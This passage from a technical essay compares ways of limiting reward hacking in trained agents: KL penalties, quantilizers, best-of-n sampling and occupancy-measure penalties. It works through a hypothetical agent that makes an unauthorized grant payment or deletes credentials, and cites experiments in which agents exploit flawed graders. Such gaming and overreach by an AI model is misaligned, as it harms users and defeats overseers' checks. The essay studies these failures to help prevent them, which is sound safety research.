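An agent could pick a threshold $t$ and arrange for a fraction $10/t$ of its answers to have errors above it. Whatever $t$ is, this adds at least about 10 points to the average proxy score. The KL divergence from the reference is:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
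| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, answers become rarer under the reference only gradually as they get more extreme, so their log ratio grows slowly while the share of them the agent needs shrinks. With the light tail, the log ratio grows as fast as that share shrinks, and the KL stays near 10 nats.

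Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policy can reach any target score within any KL limit above zero. If the true value has a light tail and the KL limit is small, that policy's average true value is almost the same as the reference's. The proxy score can therefore grow without limit with almost no gain in true value. The result carries over to language models because the score depends only on the finished text. The policy raises the probability of every answer above a score threshold by the same factor, and that change can be expressed as token probabilities.

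This failure can also occur without KL regularization. Suppose a developer skips training and keeps only the reference policy's answers that score above a high threshold. If the scoring errors have a heavy tail, and the true value is independent of them and has a lighter tail, the average true value of the remaining answers approaches the reference policy's average as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always comes from a very large error.

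The favorable theorem assumes that errors and true values are independent and both have light tails. Under those conditions, if true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. Independence is a demanding condition. If a grader judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes mistakes about mediocre ones, and those mistakes vary more widely than true quality does, the highest scores will mostly go to mediocre answers with large errors, even if both tails are light. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

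#### Measurements of real reward models

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one also scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores on random text, which were ambiguous.

A search for text that the larger model would score as highly as possible found a best score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. That text was extremely unlikely under the chat model, with a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points. These results don't measure the errors in the rewards, and a better search might find worse cases.

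The theorem also does not show that training will find the harmful low-KL policies. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, the proxy score and the KL are more likely to grow together, which might leave room for real improvement. They are less hopeful about a KL budget. Suppose an agent can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks and how extreme the hacks are. Once the average proxy score is very large, making the hacks more extreme and lowering the quality of ordinary answers raises the score more than hacking less often would.

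#### Why a pass-or-fail reward is different

The theorem requires rewards that can grow without limit, and Kwa and colleagues suggest bounded rewards as one remedy. If finishing a task earns 1 and failing earns 0, an agent that rarely takes a forbidden route cannot make up for it by earning more each time. To raise its average completion score by 0.5 through a route that the reference policy takes once in 10,000 episodes, the agent must take that route in about half of all episodes, which requires a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from the reference.

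A KL of 3.9 nats is not much, and the odds calculation does not depend on tails. So a pass-or-fail reward prevents the agent from getting unlimited reward at almost no KL, but the agent can still commit a common violation at a moderate KL.

An agent rewarded for results could face the original problem again. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, since financial returns have heavy tails. Capping its reward would restore the bound, but the agent would have no incentive to limit losses beyond the cap.

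### Fooled graders and unauthorized means

Nearly all of these results concern the exploitation of flawed graders. The policies of Gao, Ono, Liu and their colleagues exploited a reward model or a judge, as did the unregularized policies in the gradient regularization experiments. Li and colleagues' model exploited a verifier that accepted wrong answers, and Kwa and colleagues' theorems concern errors in the score. Deng and colleagues' work comes closest to testing unauthorized means, because their model reached the reward by a shortcut, but that shortcut was in the prompt and not behind a boundary set by a user. None of these experiments recorded whether an agent stayed within what its user had allowed.

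A hack that fools a grader usually earns more reward than honest work, so strong optimization makes it more likely. Deleting the credentials during a tidy-up, by contrast, earns nothing extra. The experiments on fooled graders are therefore a better guide to tasks where the permitted route is blocked or unreliable than to cases like this one, because in those tasks the forbidden route earns more.

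A KL penalty may also be less effective at stopping an agent from using unauthorized means than at stopping it from exploiting some graders' weaknesses. Strange text that exploits a grader can contain many unlikely tokens, which add up to a large KL divergence. An unauthorized command that pays out a grant is short and looks like normal office work, so it may add little divergence. A KL penalty's success against stray brackets is therefore limited evidence that it would stop the payment.

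A direct test would be to train agents at several KL weights on tasks whose permitted route is sometimes blocked, and count both violations and completions. It would also require measuring the reference policy's violation rate when that route is blocked, because the predicted rate depends on it. The odds formula predicts a steep jump in violations over a narrow range of weights, so even a small experiment with weights on both sides of the jump could detect it.

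## Quantilization and the cap on how likely an act may become

A limit on KL divergence restrains an average, so an agent can stay within the limit while one rare act becomes common. Quantilization limits the probability of each act separately. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016), about three years before developers began using KL penalties on language models.

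A quantilizer needs a score for each action and a trusted distribution $D$, which could be how likely a person would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until they make up a share $q$ of the trusted distribution's probability. Then it picks one of those at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities:

$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the cutoff,}\\ \text{the remaining probability} & \text{if } a \text{ is at the cutoff,}\\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it.}\end{cases}$$

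With $q = 1$, a quantilizer imitates the trusted distribution. As $q$ shrinks toward zero, it becomes a search for the best-scoring action that has nonzero probability under that distribution.

Suppose the grant payment lacks a second signature, but this time there are several permitted routes. The score is the chance that the money goes out this week.

| Action | Score | Trusted distribution | 10% quantilizer | 1% quantilizer |
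|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay through the exception option | 1.00 | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Phone the second signatory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 35% | 50% |
| Ask an authorized deputy to sign | 0.85 | 4% | 40% | 0 |
| Send an urgent message | 0.80 | 12% | 20% | 0 |
| Send an ordinary email | 0.70 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a colleague to pass on a reminder | 0.60 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Raise it at the next meeting | 0.50 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
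| Report the problem to a manager | 0.40 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Leave a note in the file | 0.10 | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.00 | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average score** | | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The top three actions make up 8% of the trusted distribution, so the 10% quantilizer makes each of them ten times as likely. The urgent message fills the remaining two percentage points of the 10% and ends up with a probability of 20%. An agent that maximized the score would use the forbidden exception every time. The 10% quantilizer uses it in one episode out of 20 and gets about two-thirds of the available improvement.

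### The guarantee

The proof takes two lines. If $c(a)$ is the harm that an action does, and harm is never negative, then

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The top line holds because the quantilizer either divides an action's probability by $q$, does so with only part of that probability, or drops the action. Multiplying each side by the action's harm and summing over actions gives the bottom line. So a 10% quantilizer does at most ten times as much expected harm as the trusted distribution, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times, as stated in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful.

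Taylor also proved that no other rule scores higher for the same worst-case harm. An agent that always phones the signatory scores 0.90, against 0.87 for the 10% quantilizer, but it makes phoning 29 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If phoning is the harmful act, perhaps because the signatory is on compassionate leave, the agent does 29 times the trusted distribution's harm. The worst case for any rule is that all the harm comes from the act whose probability it raised by the largest factor. Among rules that make no act more than ten times as likely, the highest-scoring one raises the best actions to that limit, as the 10% quantilizer does. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem was the important part of Taylor's work, since training with a KL term already keeps policies close to a safe one.

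Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the idea to picking from a heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but an optimizer might pick out the rotten one. They use the same guarantee to set $q$. If the score overestimates the true value by at most $c$ on average under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's expected overestimate is at most $c/q$. A designer who believes that $c$ is 0.001 points and can accept an expected overestimate of 0.02 points would choose a $q$ of 5%.

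### A cap compared with an average

A ratio cap of $1/q$ also limits the KL divergence to $\ln(1/q)$, because no log ratio can exceed that. But a limit on the KL divergence does not impose the same cap on the ratio. The 10% quantilizer in the table has a KL divergence of 1.94 nats from the trusted distribution and takes the exception in 5% of its episodes. An agent with the same divergence that changed only how likely the exception was could take it in about half of its episodes.

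The gap between a cap on the log ratio and a cap on average KL widens for rarer acts. If no act's log ratio may exceed 5 nats, no act may become more than 148 times as likely. An act that the reference policy takes once in a million episodes then stays below 0.015% of episodes, whereas a cap of 5 nats on average KL allows it in up to 41%. With caps of 10 nats, the figures are 2.2% and 76%.

A cap also works against the extreme rewards that make a KL limit fail. Suppose a grader's errors are always at least 1 point and exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. The average error under the reference policy is then 2 points. At worst, a 1% quantilizer picks the 1% of answers with the largest errors, which average 20 points. Under a KL limit, however tight, the average error can be arbitrarily large.

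Penalizing improbable actions does not by itself cap how likely an act may become. *When to use quantilization*, also on LessWrong, considers an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for choosing an action with low trusted probability. Such an agent still tends to settle on a single action, and that action might carry all the hidden harm. In the table, an agent that maximizes the score plus 0.05 times $\ln D(a)$ always uses the exception, because its total is 0.735 and the total for phoning is 0.732. A KL penalty also rewards the agent for spreading its choices. At $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal KL-penalized agent uses the exception 34% of the time, which is still 68 times the trusted rate.

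### Is KL-penalized training accidental quantilization?

Some people in AI safety describe KL-penalized reinforcement learning as a neater form of quantilization that developers arrived at by accident, because outputs degenerated without it. The claim has some mathematical support. Dividing the optimal policy by the reference policy gives each episode's ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

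Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The numerator is then at most $e^{1/\beta}$. $Z$ is the reference's average of $e^{R/\beta}$, so it is at least 1. If the reference earns the full reward in a share $s$ of its attempts, those attempts alone contribute $s\,e^{1/\beta}$ to $Z$. Together these facts give

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;\le\; \min\!\left(e^{1/\beta},\; \frac{1}{s}\right).$$

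So the optimal policy does obey a ratio cap, and on tasks that the reference can already do, the cap is fairly tight. This table gives the factor by which training raises the probability of each successful episode when the reward is pass or fail:

| Reference succeeds | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
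| 1% | 60 | 99.6 | 100 |
| once in 10,000 | 146 | 6,900 | 10,000 |
| once in a million | 148 | 21,600 | 998,000 |

If the reference policy solves a task 20% of the time, training with a KL penalty can make any particular way of solving it at most five times as likely, however weak the penalty. So an overreach that occurs in 1% of the reference policy's attempts can rise to 5% at most.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of each successful episode approaches $1/s$ times its probability under the reference policy, and the probability of each failure approaches zero. The limit is the reference policy conditioned on success, the same filter that Li and colleagues describe. With a pass-or-fail score, it is also a quantilizer with $q = s$, because the successes are the top-scoring fraction $s$ of the reference policy's episodes.

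The designer of a quantilizer chooses one $q$ for every task, but under KL-penalized training the effective $q$ is the reference's success rate on the task, which nobody chose. When overreach is the only way to finish and the reference resorts to it once in 10,000 episodes, the cap rises to 10,000, which is too loose to prevent the overreach. A 1% quantilizer facing the same blocked payment would use the exception in 1% of episodes. In the other 99% it would stop and report the missing signature, as the reference does. It accepts a low score on a task that the reference almost never completes, a safety property that the KL-penalized agent lacks.

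The correspondence also depends on how developers set up training. The cap is $e^{1/\beta}$ when rewards span one point. A reward model whose scores span ten points has a cap of $e^{10/\beta}$, and one without an upper limit may have no cap at all. A KL budget sets $\beta$ indirectly and can push it very low. In the one-in-a-million example, a budget of 5 nats corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.074, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ about 740,000. These caps apply only at the optimum, and real training can raise the probability of some acts further.

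### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling caps how much more likely an act can become, without any training. It draws $n$ acts from a trusted model and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an act only if it draws that act at least once, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the act's probability under the trusted model. Best-of-10 sampling therefore makes no act more than ten times as likely.

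On the payment example, best-of-10 uses the exception in 4.9% of episodes and has an average score of 0.84. The 10% quantilizer, which has the same cap, averages 0.87 because it never returns a mediocre action, while best-of-10 occasionally does when none of its ten draws is good.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models in this way, questions whether the method is worth the computation. Making the selection twice as strict takes twice as many samples. Ten doublings, which means choosing the best of about 1,000 answers, take about 1,000 times as much computation as generating one answer, and developers may get more from a larger model. A reply under the post suggests training a second model on the selected answers, which would move the extra computation from use to training. But this would weaken the guarantee, because the cap applies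 to the sampler and the second model only approximates it. The second model may therefore give some harmful act a higher probability than the cap allows.

Each attempt an agent makes at a task can change files or move money. If it makes ten attempts in the live system, the nine it discards still have their effects, so the expected harm is ten times that of one attempt, rather than at most ten times. Running each attempt in a separate copy of the environment avoids this, but copying is easy for a code repository and not for a bank.

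### How safe the trusted distribution has to be

A $q$-quantilizer can cause up to $1/q$ times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, so that distribution has to be safer than the developer's target by the same factor. To guarantee fewer than one violation per 1,000 episodes with a 1% quantilizer, a developer would need a reference with fewer than one per 100,000. Confirming that rate by sampling, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 episodes without a violation.

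Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their average error. They also worry about the choice of $q$, because lowering it keeps improving the apparent performance while the risk rises, "until (possibly sudden) failure". In the payment table, going from a 10% to a 1% quantilizer raises the average score by less than 0.09 but increases the rate of the forbidden payment from 5% to 50%. At a $q$ of 0.5%, the agent makes the forbidden payment every time.

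*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting a language model to act as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The model might imitate someone who only believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person makes the imitation more useful but raises the odds of bad outcomes. As $q$ shrinks, the sampler reaches less typical characters, one of which might be a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. A commenter who accepts the statistics of quantilization still thinks the larger danger is a training distribution that was never safe.

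The margin must also cover imitation errors. If an imitation model gives a 1% chance to an act that its demonstrators would always refuse, a 10% quantilizer based on the model may take that act 10% of the time. Ratio caps have an advantage over KL limits here because they multiply predictably. If the model makes no act more than three times as likely as people do, and the quantilizer makes no act more than ten times as likely as the model does, then the agent makes no act more than 30 times as likely as people do. But ordinary imitation training reduces an average log ratio, not the largest ratio, so it does not guarantee the factor of three.

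### Capping steps and capping plans

A cap on each step is much weaker than the same cap on a whole plan. The credential misuse in the earlier example needs five choices in a row, each of which the reference makes 6% of the time. If the agent applies a 10% quantilizer to each choice separately, and each risky choice scores best, the probability of each rises to 60%. The agent then completes the sequence in 7.8% of episodes, 100,000 times as often as the reference. If it quantilizes over whole plans, the tenfold cap applies to the complete sequence, and the agent misuses the credential less than once in 100,000 episodes.

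If each step can raise an action's probability by at most a factor of $r$, $N$ steps can raise the probability of a whole sequence of actions by a factor of up to $r^N$. A cap of two per step permits a roughly millionfold increase over 20 steps, and an agent working on software may take hundreds of steps.

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where choices follow one another. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent can still choose each action from the current state alone, and an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Planning over many steps is therefore manageable when there are few enough states to list. For a language model, every different transcript is a different state, so there are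 too many to list.

KL-penalized training has an advantage when the penalty covers the whole episode, because the limits of $e^{1/\beta}$ and $1/s$ then apply to the whole episode and don't compound with every step.

### Quantilizers and power

Some objections concern what a quantilizer would choose within the cap. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that many kinds of decision-makers tend toward situations that leave more outcomes open, whatever their goals. These decision-makers include perfect optimizers, agents that settle for a good enough result, best-of-$k$ samplers and quantilizers.

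They illustrate the argument with the video game Pac-Man. Going left leads to a ghost and ends the game, while going right leads to a choice between a cherry and an apple. If the three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a perfect optimizer avoids the ghost in four of the six possible orders. A quantilizer with $q = 1/2$, whose trusted distribution gives each outcome a probability of one-third, chooses the best outcome two-thirds of the time and the second best one-third of the time. It is therefore also more likely to survive than to die in four of the six orders. If going right led to 500 outcomes, survival would be more likely than death for at least 500 times as many value assignments as the reverse.

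The result for quantilizers depends heavily on assuming a uniform trusted distribution. An agent choosing uniformly among the three outcomes already survives two times out of three, so the quantilizer inherits most of its tendency to survive. A distribution drawn from people at work would seldom include taking control of resources. If it did so once in a million episodes, a 1% quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000, whatever Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies about the average goal. Their theorem also counts over all possible goals, whereas a developer chooses a particular one. Still, it shows that "optimizing less hard" provides no protection without a good reference.

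Another chooser on the list picks each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This is the optimal KL-penalized policy when the reference is uniform, so the same result applies to KL regularization in that case.

An agent that only needs a good enough result might also get around its own limits by building a maximizer to produce it. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That condition seems doubtful for a coding agent, because programmers write search and optimization routines every day, and writing one would not be unusual under a reference that learned from them. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds another agent.

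### When quantilizing beats imitating

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an agent's true performance into the explicit reward it optimizes and an implicit reward that nobody wrote down. He assumes only that the demonstrators lose at most $k$ in implicit reward on average. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on which implicit rewards are possible.

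If hidden harms can be arbitrarily large but hidden benefits cannot, a quantilizer with a well-chosen $q$ has the best guarantee. If there are no hidden benefits, its performance is at least its average explicit reward minus $k/q$. If hidden harms have a limit and hidden benefits don't, either imitation or outright optimization has a better guarantee than the quantilizer. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

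An office agent seems to fit the case that favors quantilizing, since an unauthorized payment can do far more hidden damage than an unusually tactful email can do hidden good. But for fully general, autonomous tasks, *When to use quantilization* argues that imitation is the only safe choice in theory, because actions can have complicated effects, both good and bad, far into the future.

Even in the favorable case, imitation may be the better choice. In the payment example, suppose the only hidden harm comes from using the exception and equals $h$ points. Moving from imitation to the 10% quantilizer gains 0.30 points of score and makes the exception 4.5 percentage points more likely. That is worthwhile only if $h$ is below about 6.6, so an unauthorized payment must be less than seven times as bad as a completed payment is good. Moving from the 10% to the 1% quantilizer is worthwhile only if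 $h$ is below 0.19.

Carey also ran experiments on three games with demonstrations from people. In each one he deliberately trained on a flawed reward:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley, and the flawed reward was how far right it was. A reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward, and the flawed reward was how far it leaned forward. The agent leaned and fell over.
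- In Video Pinball, the flawed reward was the game's own score, and the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

Carey's quantilizers, which imitated only the demonstrations that scored best on the flawed reward, outperformed the reinforcement learning agents in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the 1% quantilizer was clearly better in Hopper, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those was Video Pinball, the only game with a limit on hidden benefits and the only one for which the theory gives a guarantee. Small samples may partly explain the weaker result there, since the best 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is only about four demonstrations.

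#### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a cleaning robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper's quantilizing agent visits every state, notes the observed rewards, picks a state at random from those with a reward above a threshold, and stays in it.

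Suppose 0.1% of states are corrupt, say one in 1,000. With the threshold at its best value of about 0.968, the assumptions guarantee that at least 32 states look good enough. At most one of those is corrupt, so the agent gets a true reward of at least 0.968 with a probability of at least 96.8%. Its average loss compared with the ideal is therefore at most about 0.06. For a corrupt share $\varepsilon$, the general bound is

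$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

Under the same conditions, agents that maximized the observed reward, or their best estimate of the true one, could lose almost everything.

The bound makes the generous assumptions that the agent can always reach any state, can never get stuck, and has plenty of good states to choose from. An agent that has to visit every state before choosing would already have tried deleting the credentials. The assumption about good states matters more for overreach, because having many of them keeps the corrupt state a small part of the pool. That assumption fails when a payment is blocked and the only high-scoring state is the one that breaks the rule.

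### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), considers making agents optimize less strongly but rejects this as a practical measure. It attributes to Taylor the intuition that an agent needs more optimization to discover a reward hack than to discover the behavior its designers want. But limiting optimization restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and Google DeepMind expects a "significant performance cost" that makes the approach not worthwhile.

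The cap's arithmetic supports this judgment for hard tasks. If the reference solves a task in a share $s$ of attempts, an agent with a cap of $1/q$ can solve it in at most $s/q$ of them. If the reference solves a task once in 1,000 tries, a 1% quantilizer succeeds at most 10% of the time, even if every solution is legitimate. Long episodes make the problem worse, because a cap of 100 on whole transcripts allows a total log ratio of at most 4.6 nats. Over 16,000 tokens, that averages about 0.0003 nats per token for any change in how the agent works.

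A cap reduces performance much less on tasks that the reference already solves fairly often. A task with a 20% starting rate needs only a fivefold increase for perfect success, and a 1% quantilizer would allow a hundredfold increase. A developer could therefore approximate a cap with ordinary KL-penalized training by leaving out tasks that the reference solves less than, say, 1% of the time. The optimal policy would then raise no episode's probability more than a hundredfold on any remaining task. This filter would remove most blocked tasks, unless the reference itself breaks the rule that blocks them at least 1% of the time.

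Applying the rule would take several hundred attempts per task, because a task with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 100 attempts. The rule would also remove difficult but legitimate tasks, which an agent can learn the most from.

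## Measuring distance in outcomes instead of actions

A KL penalty and a ratio cap both depend on how likely the reference policy was to write the agent's tokens. Users care more about what those tokens do to their files and money, and a small change in probability can come with a large change in these effects, or the reverse.

Suppose the reference deletes temporary files with a shell command 90% of the time and with a short Python script the other 10%. An agent that always uses the script has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the reference, although it deletes the same files. A second agent keeps the reference's mix of the two methods but also deletes .env.old, the only copy of the credentials, in half of its episodes, while the reference does so in 1%. The second agent's KL divergence from the reference is only 1.6 nats.

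Two identical commands can also have different effects. If an agent repeats a payment, for example, the money goes out twice. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites Li (2026), who found that frontier agents repeated a write, an action that changes stored data, in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

Changing a few tokens can alter the result even when each change looks harmless. *Sparse but Critical* reports a test in which the original model chose about 29 tokens in each answer by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 25.5% to below 8.3%, roughly the original model's level. Most of the substituted tokens were plausible, and many would have meant the same to a human reader.

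*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post, discusses this gap through a thought experiment in which a man in a wheelchair asks a wish-granting device to get his mother out of a burning building, and the device blows the building up. The post suggests that modern training makes such solutions less likely because it limits changes in the probabilities of actions, but concedes that designers really want to limit changes in outcomes. A reply argues that the KL term works mostly sentence by sentence. It prevents gibberish, but a model can still write "long beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is that egregious reward hacking" is the right plan.

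The reply gives an intuition rather than experimental evidence. It is also slightly overstated, because a plan that the reference policy almost never follows does accumulate KL over the episode.

### Occupancy measures

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed comparing the situations that two policies reach. Their tool is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state $s$ and takes each action $a$ there:

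$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left(P_0 + \gamma P_1 + \gamma^2 P_2 + \cdots\right).$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to one.

One of their test environments simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the agent chooses the insulin doses. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy reward counts the cost of insulin. An agent trained on the proxy learns to give slightly less insulin at each step than the reference would. Each dose looks normal, so the two policies are close in their actions. But over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, which the reference rarely allows, so the policies' occupancy measures are far apart.

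### A guarantee from chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy reward as one that is *$r$-correlated* with the true reward, meaning that the two have correlation $r > 0$ over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives like a person. An agent that controls a few of the cars and maximizes average speed parks one of them on the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind it wait forever. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation between average speed and short commutes under human driving did not reveal the problem. The researchers call this reward hacking because the trained policy earns less true reward than the reference policy, which is a narrower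 test than whether the designers intended the behavior.

To measure distance they use chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}\right] - 1.$$

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the reference's, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself. If the reference takes an action once in a million episodes and the agent takes it in 10% of episodes, the KL divergence for that single decision is 1.06 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000.

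Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the agent's gains over the reference in each reward, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference. The main theorem is

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. Subtracting $r$ times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.
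2. When a policy moves away from the reference, the average of any quantity changes by at most its standard deviation under the reference times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. The remainder can therefore supply at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy's gain. Any further gain must come from the true reward.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.25, the deduction is 0.3. If the proxy has risen by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least 0.125, but if the proxy has risen by only 0.2, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.125. Maximizing the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ raises this guaranteed minimum. The guarantee also holds for heavy-tailed errors, where a KL limit fails, as long as their variance is finite.

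The theorem has limits that matter for overreach. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments the guaranteed gain never rises above zero, even though a better policy exists. The chi-squared divergence is also infinite for any policy that enters a state the reference never reaches, however good that state is. The true reward is an average over everything the agent does, so better work on most tasks can hide violations on a few.

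The assumption that the completion score correlates positively with the true reward fails for the grant payment that lacks a second signature. If the agent can finish only by breaking the rule, the score is high exactly when the true reward is low. The correlation may still be positive across a mix of ordinary and blocked tasks, so a developer who measured only the overall correlation would not see the problem.

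#### How the two penalties treat rare acts

Chi-squared could still discourage the forbidden payment, because its size depends much more strongly on how rare an act was. Suppose the reference makes the payment with probability $p$ and the agent raises this to $q$. The gain in completion score is $q-p$, and

$$\sqrt{\chi^2} = \frac{q-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The expected reward gain and the penalty $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ both grow in proportion to $q-p$, so the agent keeps the payment rate at $p$ if $\lambda$ is above $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and otherwise always makes the payment. This threshold is about 0.01 when $p$ is one in 10,000 and 0.001 when it is one in a million, so making the reference 100 times more careful lets a developer use a penalty ten times weaker. The same change lowers the KL penalty's threshold by only about a third.

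The same arithmetic applies to good solutions, so at $\lambda = 0.05$ an agent would not learn any that the reference policy finds less often than about once in 400 attempts.

#### Why a penalty on actions gives no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action probabilities cannot provide a general bound of this kind. The proof covers KL, chi-squared and every other divergence in the same family, and it holds for any increasing function of the penalty.

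In their counterexample, the proxy swaps the values of a good state and a bad state but agrees with the true reward elsewhere, which keeps the overall correlation positive. An agent can move from the good state to the bad one but cannot return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reference that moves with probability 1% per step spends about half its discounted time in the bad state, and an agent that moves with probability 2% spends about two-thirds. The agent's KL divergence from the reference is 0.004 nats per step in the good state and zero in the bad one.

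If $\gamma$ is 0.999, the two probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2%. The agent still spends two-thirds of its time in the bad state, but the KL per step is ten times smaller. For any penalty formula, some environment has a horizon long enough to make the penalty smaller than the gain in proxy reward.

This argument rules out a universal guarantee, but a particular penalty may still work in a particular environment. The counterexample also relies on reward that keeps accumulating after the move, as with blood glucose or traffic. It applies less directly to an agent that receives a single completion reward at the end, because that agent has a fixed amount to gain and its KL over the whole episode does not shrink as the episode gets longer.

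### What happened in the simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings, including insulin and traffic. In a simulated pandemic, an agent set lockdown levels using a proxy reward that ignored political consequences. In a small grid, a tomato-watering robot could stand in a spot from which every tomato looked watered. They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter chat model against a tiny reward model and used a much larger reward model for the true score.

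The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best weight for each penalty. Higher is better, and the insulin and traffic figures are in thousands.

| Training | Insulin | Traffic | Pandemic | Tomatoes | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL over actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
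| Chi-squared over actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL over occupancy | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | 6.86 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared over occupancy | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 | same as actions |
| Trained on true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 | not run |

The difference is clearest in the insulin results. Without a penalty, the patient's health collapsed. Penalties on actions prevented the collapse, but none of the 21 combinations of divergence and weight beat the reference policy. The chi-squared occupancy penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward.

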